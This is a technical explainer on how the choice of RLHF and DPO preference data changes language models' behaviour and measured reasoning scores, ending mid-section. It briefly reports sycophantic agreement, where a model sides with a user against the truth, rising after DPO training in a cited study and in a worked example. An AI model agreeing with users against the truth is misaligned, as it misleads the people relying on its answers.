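# How the choice of RLHF data changes what a language model does on reasoning tasks

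## What RLHF data are, and the difference between behaviour and capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on judgements about which answers to a question are better. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people and AI models can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write one. RLHF data consist of the questions, the competing answers and the judgements.

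The choice of RLHF data affects a model's habits as well as its tone and politeness. After training, a model may check its arithmetic more or less often, guess where it used to decline, side with a user who is wrong, or hedge. Each of these habits can change its score on reasoning tests, even if training gave it no new capabilities.

### One problem through the stages of training

In a school problem, pencils come in packs of 12. Mia buys 4 packs and gives 9 pencils away. How many does she have left? The answer is 39.

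A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Given the pencil problem, it may continue with a correct solution, a wrong number, or a second word problem, as a school worksheet would. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this range. Developers collect prompts with example answers ("4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 9 = 39, so Mia has 39 pencils left") and train the model to make those answers more probable. The examples may come from people or from stronger models. In both cases the model learns by imitation, without examples of what to avoid.

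Preference pairs supply that contrast. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). For the pencils, the chosen answer might end in 39 and the rejected one, which leaves out the subtraction, in 48. Both answers might instead end in 39, one with the working and one without, and such a pair can teach the model how to lay out an answer rather than how to do the arithmetic. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his online book on the method, stresses that "chosen" means better than the alternative shown, so a chosen answer may still be wrong.

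In the classic form of RLHF, developers next use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Its training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, and it can then score answers that nobody has judged. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to the pencil problem, the reward model scores each, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point, so in theory training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

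Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is related to RLHF, but a program replaces the preference judgement. The program finds the final answer in the model's text, compares it with the correct answer, 39, and returns 1 or 0. The quality of the working does not affect the reward. Much of the public evidence on reasoning comes from RLVR or SFT, so applying it to preference training requires some care.

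Developers often combine the stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a mixture of checkers and language-model judges. The Instruct version with seven billion parameters (7B) scored 65.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME 2024, its scores at the same stages were 6.7, 23.5 and 44.3. We cannot tell from the scores alone what kind of change produced these large gains.

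### Where developers select the data

Despite the name, much RLHF data now contains no human judgement. Human data are expensive, and many teams use AI judges instead. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. Dolci, the openly published data for the OLMo 3 models, are synthetic, but they show each decision. The preference set for the Instruct model has about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides them into 125,000 pairs labelled by a rule of thumb, 125,000 labelled by a GPT judge, and 10,000 from conversations with several turns.

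The first decision is which prompts to use. About 27,000 of the prompts in that set, roughly a tenth, come from mathematics collections. Adding prompts from a field does not always improve scores in that field. When the OLMo team added coding prompts, the coding scores fell. The difficulty of the prompts also matters. Before the reinforcement learning of the 7B Think model, a version that writes out long reasoning, the team sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped every prompt that the model solved six or more times (above a threshold of 62.5%). The pencil problem would almost certainly be dropped. If all eight attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, the algorithm has no better answer to reinforce.

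Whoever builds the dataset must also choose which models write the answers. For the rule-of-thumb pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. The labels depend only on which model wrote each answer, and nobody compared the two texts. When both models arrive at 39, their answers can differ only in how they got there. The rejected answers are still useful. In a test on a 7B Think checkpoint, *Olmo 3* reports that SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with the weak ones raised it to 72.9. The Qwen pairs also depart from common advice, since Lambert recommends answers from the model being trained or a closely related one.

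The data also depend on the judge that compares the answers. In mathematics this can be a checker, which marks an answer ending in 39 as chosen and any other as rejected. Human and AI judges have biases. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, a good opening and agreement with the rater's own beliefs, so a judge might well prefer a long, confident wrong solution to a bare "39". A better judge does not guarantee better data. The OLMo team changed its judge from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and updated the pool of models that wrote the answers, but the results were no better, or even worse, than with the older data set. The team suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, which left little contrast within a pair. It then made sure that weak models contributed to every comparison and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

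Finally, developers discard some pairs. To stop the Instruct model from becoming wordy, the OLMo team limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). It applied this limit only to the chat and multi-turn pairs, and it notes that longer answers help on reasoning tasks. If the limit had also covered mathematics, it would have removed a pair with a 200-token worked solution as the chosen answer and a bare wrong number as the rejected one, even though that pair could teach the model to write out the steps. The team also removed prompts that overlap with test questions, because otherwise a higher score might reflect memory.

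### Behaviour as a rate, capability within a budget

In this report, a behaviour is something a model does at a measurable rate under stated conditions. If a model redoes the subtraction in 120 of 1,000 answers to problems like Mia's, with no instruction to check, its checking rate is 12% for those prompts and sampling settings. The same model might check 90% of its answers if the prompt included "check your work", so a checking rate means little without its conditions.

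Preference data can change such rates substantially. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured sycophantic agreement, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth, at each training stage of OLMo-3-7B. The rate more than doubled after DPO and remained elevated through RLVR. DPO on the rule-of-thumb pairs alone led to a higher rate than DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone, so the rate depended on the choice of pairs as well as the method.

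Capability is harder to define than behaviour. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They treat the prompt as a background condition, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects a vase. An expert who fails in bad light may still have the skill. Success is not always evidence of a capability. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's answer is correct but does not show whether it can add.

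Reliability alone does not determine how much effort may go into finding the skill. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so almost any model could produce 39 by chance. In a position paper, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore count only what a model can produce in practice within finite budgets of sampling, search and computing. They call training elicitation if it makes such behaviour more likely, and creation if it brings new behaviour within reach. They add that the training method alone does not determine which has happened. SFT on solutions from a stronger model may add behaviour that was previously out of reach, while reinforcement learning under a tight penalty may only change how likely existing behaviours are.

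The budget may consist of prompts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adding a direction to the model's internal activations) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. It also requires that the performance survive small changes in wording. The budget may also consist of samples. A model that gets a problem right once in 100 attempts on average has a 95% chance of at least one correct answer in 300. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, a program that guesses at random in that range does equally well. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets a minimum success probability to separate lucky guesses from stable ability.

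A third kind of budget is light retraining. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses toy models to argue that if a model performs well after absorbing little information from the training data, it probably had the ability already, while needing a lot of information suggests that the training taught it. None of these approaches has a natural stopping point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that tests for dangerous capabilities could always include some further way to improve a model's performance, and that the right amount of effort is an open question. The choice of budget is therefore a convention, and a claim about capability is incomplete without it.

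### What a higher score leaves open

Suppose a model works out the right number for 70 of 100 word problems, but the test program counts only answers inside a box, a piece of mathematical markup. The model uses the box half the time, whether its answer is right or wrong, so its expected score is 35. If training raises its use of the box to 95%, its expected score rises to 66.5 without any change in its arithmetic.

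Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, used different programs to score the same answers from a 7B base model and its RLVR-trained successor to 500 school science questions. The trained model's gain was 30.6 points when the program counted only boxed answers, 9.8 when it also accepted answers stated in the text, and 1.0 with another program that picked up more of the base model's unboxed answers. Across four 7B pairs of models, on multiple-choice tests outside the mathematics they had trained on, 82% of the reported gain came from answer format. For a 32B pair with a different training recipe, the figure was about 2%, because that base model already boxed its answers when asked.

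Format can also explain only part of a gain, leaving the rest hard to classify as behaviour or capability. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) trained a model from rewards under a privacy constraint. The model's score on MATH rose by 2.51 points under strict scoring and by 1.26 when answers did not have to be boxed. All of the gain came from the 668 problems, out of 4,499, where the base model had boxed no answer; on the rest, the trained model did very slightly worse. The 1.26 points may reflect better reasoning, or only a habit of finishing solutions that the base model left without a clear answer.

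The effect of omitting the box depends on the test. According to *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026), missing boxes caused most of the failures to extract an answer on MATH. On GSM8K, which contains word problems much like Mia's, the same study accepted several forms of answer, even just the last number in the text, and extraction failed for fewer than 0.1% of the outputs.

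Scores can collapse for the same reason. *Olmo 3* reports an experiment on midtraining, which is a late phase of building the base model and so not RLHF. Special chat markers in the data made the model print those markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score dropped from 49.43 to 0. With the same template written as ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The paper attributes the drop mainly to broken answer parsing, so the zero is not evidence that the model had lost the ability to solve the problems.

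A change in format is real, and useful to anyone whose software reads the boxed answer, but it is a change in behaviour rather than capability. There are four outcomes to distinguish.

| Outcome | What has changed, for a stated budget | In the pencil problem |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour surfaced | The model does more often what it could already do | It now checks the subtraction unasked; before, it did so only on request |
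| Behaviour suppressed | The model does less often what it can still do | It gives a bare number, but writes out the working on request |
| Ability gained | The model succeeds reliably where it used to fail | It solves two-step problems that no prompt or number of samples in the budget had solved before |
| Ability lost | The model fails where it used to succeed reliably | Nothing in the budget brings the right answer back |

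Whether the score rises or falls does not determine the row. Surfacing a behaviour can lower the score, as when a model learns to agree with a user who insists on 48, and a single training run can produce several of these outcomes at once. The row also depends on how many samples the model is allowed per problem. *Olmo 3* treats the DPO gains of its Think model as an expansion of what the model can solve, partly because the model was more likely than the SFT model to produce at least one correct answer to an AIME problem, even with up to 32 samples. If the SFT model could match it with a thousand samples, the same gain would count as a surfaced behaviour at that larger budget.

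## How preference pairs raise or lower the rate of a behaviour

A preference pair records which of two answers won, but not by how much. To turn many such results into numbers, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer to a prompt a hidden score, the reward r, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

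P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. When one answer's reward is 0.85 higher, its chance is 70%. A win rate of w implies a reward gap of ln(w/(1 − w)). Adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change any win rate, so only the gaps matter. A reward model learns rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

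Giving each answer a single score cannot capture every set of preferences. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) therefore counts the step from pairs to scores as one of two approximations in RLHF. The other is the assumption that the reward model also correctly scores new answers that the language model writes during training.

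### From rewards to new probabilities

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model among answers that the reward model can score accurately, and it preserves variety. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

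J(p) = average of r(y) − β × average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

Here y is an answer, p₀(y) its probability under the starting model and p(y) its probability under the model in training. Both averages run over the answers that the model in training would give. The second average, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model moves towards answers that used to be rare. The number β sets the price of moving. The best possible model, q, is

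q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites the objective in terms of q. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into J(p) makes the p₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J(p) = β ln Z − β × average of ln(p(y)/q(y))

The first term does not depend on p. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q, so J is highest there. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

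The normalising constant Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Training multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. When β is small, even a small gap can make the higher-reward answer far more likely than the other.

### Why everything that goes with winning earns a reward

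Raters do not score checking, length and politeness separately. They pick an answer, and the reward model has to work out what the winners have in common. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the resulting reward as a sum with one term for each property of the answer. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, every property multiplies the answer's probability by a factor of its own:

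q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r₁(y)/β) × exp(r₂(y)/β) × …

Suppose r₁ is the term for checking the subtraction in a word problem and r₂ is the term for opening with a compliment. If the winning answers contain more compliments than the losing ones, r₂ is positive, even if no rater cared about compliments. Separating the terms this way assumes that the properties are statistically independent, but often they aren't. Checking the subtraction makes an answer longer, so a reward for length will also make checking more common.

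Bhalla and colleagues tested whether data can teach a model such habits by altering the Dolci data and training Llama-3.1-8B on them. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts to show a chosen trait, such as formality or overconfidence. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they made new pairs in which the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The model picked up all five traits they tried. Because both the SFT and DPO data showed the trait, the result does not isolate the effect of the pairs. The same group uses interpretability tools to look for such properties in a data set before training.

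### A worked example: checking

A hypothetical model checks its work in 10% of its answers. It solves 80% of problems when it checks and 50% when it does not, so its accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%. In preference pairs where only one answer includes a check, that answer is preferred 70% of the time, so the reward gap between answers with and without a check is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Pairs where both answers include a check, or neither does, do not affect this gap.

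The starting rate of checking is 10%, which is odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. With β = 0.5, training multiplies these odds by exp(0.85/0.5), about 5.5. The new odds are 0.61, which is a rate of 38%.

| Checked answer wins | β | Odds of checking multiplied by | Checking rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 10% | 53% |
| 70% of pairs | 0.5 | 5.4 | 38% | 61% |
| 70% of pairs | 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.8% | 80% |
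| 50% of pairs | any | 1 | 10% | 53% |
| 30% of pairs | 0.5 | 0.18 | 2% | 51% |

With β = 0.1, accuracy rises by 27 points only because the model checks its answers more often. Its accuracy when it checks, and when it doesn't, is the same as before. In the last row, training on the preferences of raters who favour short answers nearly eliminates checking, so accuracy falls even though the model can still check as well as before.

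The same raters' preferences can produce any row of the table, depending on which pairs are kept for training. Suppose 100 pairs differ in checking, and raters prefer the answer that includes a check in 70 of them. If a filter happens to drop 40 of those 70, each side has 30 wins. The gap is then zero, so the checking rate stays at 10%.

The success rates of the two methods stay fixed because the invented reward depends only on whether the model checks. If right answers also won more often than wrong ones, the formula would move probability from wrong to right answers within each method. The example also assumes a checking rate of 10% on every problem. A model that always checked on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest would have the same average rate, but no reward could change that rate. On each problem, one of the two methods would have zero probability, and multiplying zero by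 any factor gives zero.

Language models rarely assign a behaviour a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect. If one in a million of the model's answers includes a check, the formula with β = 0.1 gives a rate of about 0.5%. But a reinforcement learning run that samples 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of sampling even one such answer, and it cannot reward a behaviour that never appears in its samples. Bhalla and colleagues think that if a trait is too rare after SFT, it is almost surely impossible to teach it without damaging the model, so they put their traits into the SFT data first. DPO doesn't need the model to produce the behaviour during training, because other models may have written the answers in the pairs, but the same multiplication still determines its ideal result.

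### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the end point of a perfect optimisation, but real runs stop before reaching it. The final rate of a behaviour therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

The formula also treats every prompt separately, as if the model were a table with one entry per answer. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on pairs about pencils will probably change its answers about apples, and may change its answers about history. No formula gives the size of these changes. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiment, the same altered data often led to different rates of a trait on two sets of test prompts.

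To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues substitute r(y) = β ln(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z into the Bradley–Terry model, where Z cancels. The win probability then depends only on how far training has moved the odds between the two answers, and DPO adjusts the language model until these probabilities fit the recorded wins. In the checking example, the best fit at β = 0.5 again multiplies the odds by 5.4, so DPO and a reward model should both lead to a checking rate of 38%.

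At 38%, the model still skips the check most of the time, although raters prefer checked answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that, in general, the trained model favours the preferred answer only if gap/β is larger than the starting model's log-odds against it. Here, β would have to be below 0.39. They stress that DPO rewards improvement over the starting model, so its loss can fall while the model continues to favour the rejected answer. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise for the same goal only when the starting model meets this condition for every pair.

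A more serious problem arises when one kind of answer always wins. If a program marks right answers as chosen and wrong ones as rejected, the win rate is 100% and the implied gap, ln(1/0), is infinite. The ideal model then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero at any β. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, credit this argument to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues and extend it to whole data sets. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each answer's probability independently. Every pair with a single label then looks like a certain win, even if a larger group of raters would have split 70 to 30. They consider this close to practice because data sets usually have only one or a few labels per pair and models have billions of parameters. In their analysis, β can slow the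 fall in the rejected answers' probabilities, but those probabilities still end at zero.

A model trained with DPO may not end up favouring the chosen answers. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both probabilities decline, as long as the rejected answer's declines faster. Fisch and colleagues show that some optimal solutions give almost all the probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024), a purely theoretical analysis, finds that the loss lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones.

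Mathematics is especially prone to this. A right and a wrong solution to the pencil problem may both begin with 4 × 12 = 48, so an update against the wrong solution also makes that correct step less likely. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* that the updates from preferred and rejected answers opposed each other much more strongly on competition problems than on film reviews or general chat. On the competition problems, the rejected answers also produced the larger updates.

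DPO on right and wrong solutions can still work. In the same study, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.8 to 47.9. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 2 points, about the same as from SFT, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained almost nothing. A finite training run can therefore be useful even when the reward gap is infinite, but the formula is then a poor guide to how much the run will change the model.

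### Two controlled tests

The clearest tests of this account come from RLVR. The objective has the same form, but the reward depends on correctness, so a habit such as checking is rewarded only for the right answers it produces. The formula's predictions then depend on what training can adjust.

With β = 0.01, the outcome for the invented model depends on what training can adjust. If training could adjust each answer separately, it would remove practically all wrong answers, bringing accuracy to practically 100%. Of every 100 original answers, 53 were right and 8 of those contained a check, so the checking rate would be 8/53, or 15%. If training could adjust only how often the model checks, the change would depend on the average rewards, 0.8 with a check and 0.5 without. The odds of checking would rise by a factor of exp(0.3/0.01), around ten trillion, and the model would practically always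 check, with 80% accuracy. Real training falls somewhere between these cases.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch so that the researchers would know every solution format the models had seen. Solutions were Python functions in one data set (TinyGSM), code between special tags in another (OpenMathInstruct1) and ordinary prose in a third (OpenMathInstruct2). The team then applied RLVR with school word problems from GSM8K. A model with 150 million parameters that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to Python functions within the first pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose most during the switch. Correct answers in the other formats disappeared too, so this resembles the case in which training adjusts only the method.

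In most runs, the model ended up using the most accurate format, even if another format was more common at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in the tagged format and 28% in the Python format, and ended up using the Python format. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of tagged data in pretraining, the model ended up using the tagged format after RLVR, even though the starting shares had hardly changed and the Python format was still more accurate at the start. Its final accuracy was lower than in the first run. A model with a billion parameters moved to prose, which had been its rarest format and was less accurate than the Python format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in prose. The starting shares and accuracies were therefore not enough to predict which format a model would end up using.

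As expected, raising the penalty β from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some prose answers in the 150-million-parameter model's output. The model's final accuracy with one answer per problem was about the same, but pass@64, the chance of at least one right answer in 64, held steady instead of slipping. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those at 0.001. At such low values, the length and course of the run evidently matter more than β.

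Training changed more than the choice of format. After RLVR on GSM8K alone, a billion-parameter model that had seen all three formats improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. GPT-4.5 classified the errors that training had corrected, and for most models the most common were misread questions and faulty logic or algebra.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, built a task that separates choosing a strategy from getting better at it. They replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and set two types of problem. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting value and must find the result of several steps. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and must find the starting value. Forward reasoning, which applies the steps in order, suits evaluation, while backward reasoning, which undoes them starting from the last, suits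 inversion. They used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct one strategy or a random mixture of both, on problems with two to five steps, and then applied RLVR. The table gives the percentage of new problems with six to nine steps that each model solved.

| Strategies in the SFT data | After SFT | After RLVR on 2–5 steps | After RLVR on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
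| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both, at random | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

Within about 40 training steps, the model with both strategies learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Unlike in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, no single format took over, presumably because each strategy was best for one type of problem. This fits the formula, which applies to each prompt separately.

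The mix of prompts also changed how often each strategy appeared. When evaluation problems made up 75% or 90% of the RLVR data, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. The model was still matching strategies to problems, so the higher share alone is not evidence that training had taught a general preference for forward reasoning.

Training on harder problems also improved the backward-only model, which had no choice of strategy. Its score on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0% after RLVR on problems of six to nine steps, but fell to 25.6% after RLVR on the easier problems. RLVR can therefore change a model's skill within a method, which the checking example left out for simplicity, and the effect depends partly on the difficulty of the prompts.

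The same backward-only model stayed at about 12% on evaluation problems, little better than guessing at random among eleven symbols. Its reward on training problems did not improve either, perhaps because lucky guesses share no method that the model could learn. If training could adjust each answer separately, the model would have learned to repeat every lucky guess on those problems with certainty.

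Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge. They also tested chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the SFT data contained two-part chains, RLVR extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RLVR brought no improvement, although the model could solve the separate parts. The researchers note that this conflicts with other work in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had, so whether training can add an ability remains disputed, even in controlled settings.

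## Choosing prompts and answer pairs for reasoning tasks

Preference training needs two different answers to the same prompt, which narrows the choice of prompts. In mathematics, developers typically sample several solutions, check the final answers and pair a right solution with a wrong one. If a model solves a problem with probability p, four independent attempts include both a right and a wrong answer with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. This is 88% for p = 0.5, 34% for p = 0.9 and 4% for p = 0.99. Problems that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore mostly drop out.

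In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started from OpenR1-Math, a collection of problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They kept the problems that had at least one right and one wrong solution, then drew 16,500 of them at random.

Training on general-purpose prompts can raise a model's mathematics score. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained an 8B model on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public, general-purpose preference data set. Its score on the GSM8K word problems rose from 76.8 to between 78.6 and 80.8, depending on which answer pairs they used. They did not train a comparison model on mathematics prompts alone, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of prompt works better.

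### Who writes the answers

The chosen answers may not need to come from the strongest model available. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the two answers (the delta) can be enough to improve the model being trained, even if that model could already write something better than either.

The simplest test counts bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 of them per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO raised it to 81.1 when the preferred answer in each pair had three headings and the rejected one had two, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it stayed at about 6. The model evidently learned from the original pairs to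 write more headings, and nothing in those pairs set an upper limit.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models built on Llama 3. The Tülu 3 team had collected answers from strong models and paid for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write every chosen answer and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write every rejected one. Training on these pairs raised an 8B SFT model's average score over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original data raised it to 63.0. On MATH, both data sets raised the model's score from 31.2 to 42.6.

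However, the chosen answers were weak only on average. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scores 63.1 on MATH, about twice the student's starting score, so the student may have learned some better mathematics from it. The GSM8K result is harder to explain this way. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers and a 1B model wrote the rejected ones, the student's score rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although the 3B model scores only 75.7.

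Labelling answers by the size of the model that generated them seems to work, though it is crude. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier in which each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model's accuracy depends only on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. Let c, r and s be the cosines for the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. Given enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the student improves if

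(c − r) × (1 − s²) > s × E

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect. E measures how far the difference between the teachers points along the student's errors. With c = 0.3, r = 0.1 and s = 0.8, the teachers are right about 60% and 53% of the time and the student about 80%, but the student improves if E is below 0.09. In many dimensions, errors in random directions hardly overlap, so E is usually small. Language models trained on much the same text may well share errors, which would weaken the argument in their case.

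Widening the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen one. The student's average score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, the 72B model with the 32B model and the 72B model with the 14B model, made the student worse. In both runs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this did harm because both answers were much better than the student's own, so DPO was making good behaviour less likely.

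The OLMo 3 recipe pairs chosen answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. It keeps the size rule and the wide gap but uses a strong model for the chosen answers. *Olmo 3* also applies the rule to conversations, where the chosen and rejected final turns come either from the same two Qwen3 models or from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, respectively. It notes that larger models write longer answers, so the size rule also rewards length.

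The size rule has held up less well in other tests. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used chosen answers from Qwen3 4B or 32B and rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. Average benchmark changes ranged from −1.02% to +1.64%. The paper rejects a mismatch between the prompts and the student as the explanation, based on a test on a small OLMo 2 model with the prompts designed for it.

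### Does the gap matter more, or the chosen answer?

Pan and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict delta learning. They used the same student as Geng and colleagues, the Tülu 3 model after SFT. They ranked five answers to each prompt with a separate reward model, then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed. The table shows the results on UltraFeedback when the rejected answer was always the worst of the five. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark scored by an AI judge.

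| Chosen answer | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | 76.8 | 12.7 |
| Low | 79.3 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 78.6 | 26.7 |
| High | 79.5 | 30.9 |
| Best | 80.4 | 36.5 |

Raising the quality of the chosen answers clearly improved the chat score. When Pan and colleagues always used the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the chat score only ranged from 33.6 to 36.5. They conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. The evidence for this is much weaker on GSM8K. Choosing a low-quality answer over the worst one already gained 2.5 of the 3.6 points gained by choosing the best answer, and scores did not rise steadily as the chosen answers improved between those two levels.

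Their theory helps to reconcile the two findings. If w(y) and l(y) are the probabilities of an answer y among the chosen and the rejected answers, and the two sides are independent draws, the ideal result of DPO is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × (w(y)/l(y))^(1/β)

This has the same exponential form as before, with ln(w/l) as the reward. If β = 1 and the student itself wrote the rejected answers, l equals p₀ and they cancel. The student then becomes a copy of whoever wrote the chosen answers, so only the quality of those answers matters. Pan and colleagues add that one can't reasonably expect the student to produce answers much better than the chosen ones.

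But when a weaker model writes the rejected answers, their formula allows a student to end up ahead of both teachers in a habit it already has. Suppose the student checks its work in 40% of its answers, the writer of the chosen answers in 20% and the writer of the rejected answers in 5%. SFT on the chosen answers would pull the student down towards 20%. DPO with β = 1 would multiply the student's odds of checking by (20/80)/(5/95) = 4.75, which would raise its rate to 76%, assuming the answers differ in nothing else that matters.

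The results of Geng and colleagues also suggest that the quality of the chosen answers matters somewhat. Chosen answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B, a much weaker model than the student, helped less than the quality gap between them and the rejected answers would predict. Once the model writing the chosen answers was about as good as the student, using a better one made little difference.

A developer can also include the student's own answers, which fits Lambert's advice to stay close to the model in training. Pan and colleagues mixed the student's answers into a data set with good chosen answers. The GSM8K score rose from 80.8 to 82.2 when the student's answers made up 10% of the data, and to 81.9 when they made up 20%. With poorer chosen answers, the gains were 0.7 and 0.3 points.

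### Does the chosen answer have to be right?

In mathematics, the obvious difference between a good and a bad solution is whether the final answer is correct. Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters. They had Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, write all the solutions to the same 3,500 problems, then used DPO to train the larger Nemotron-8B on four sets of chosen and rejected solutions: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. For the pencil problem, the last set would mark the wrong answer, 48, as chosen and the right answer, 39, as rejected.

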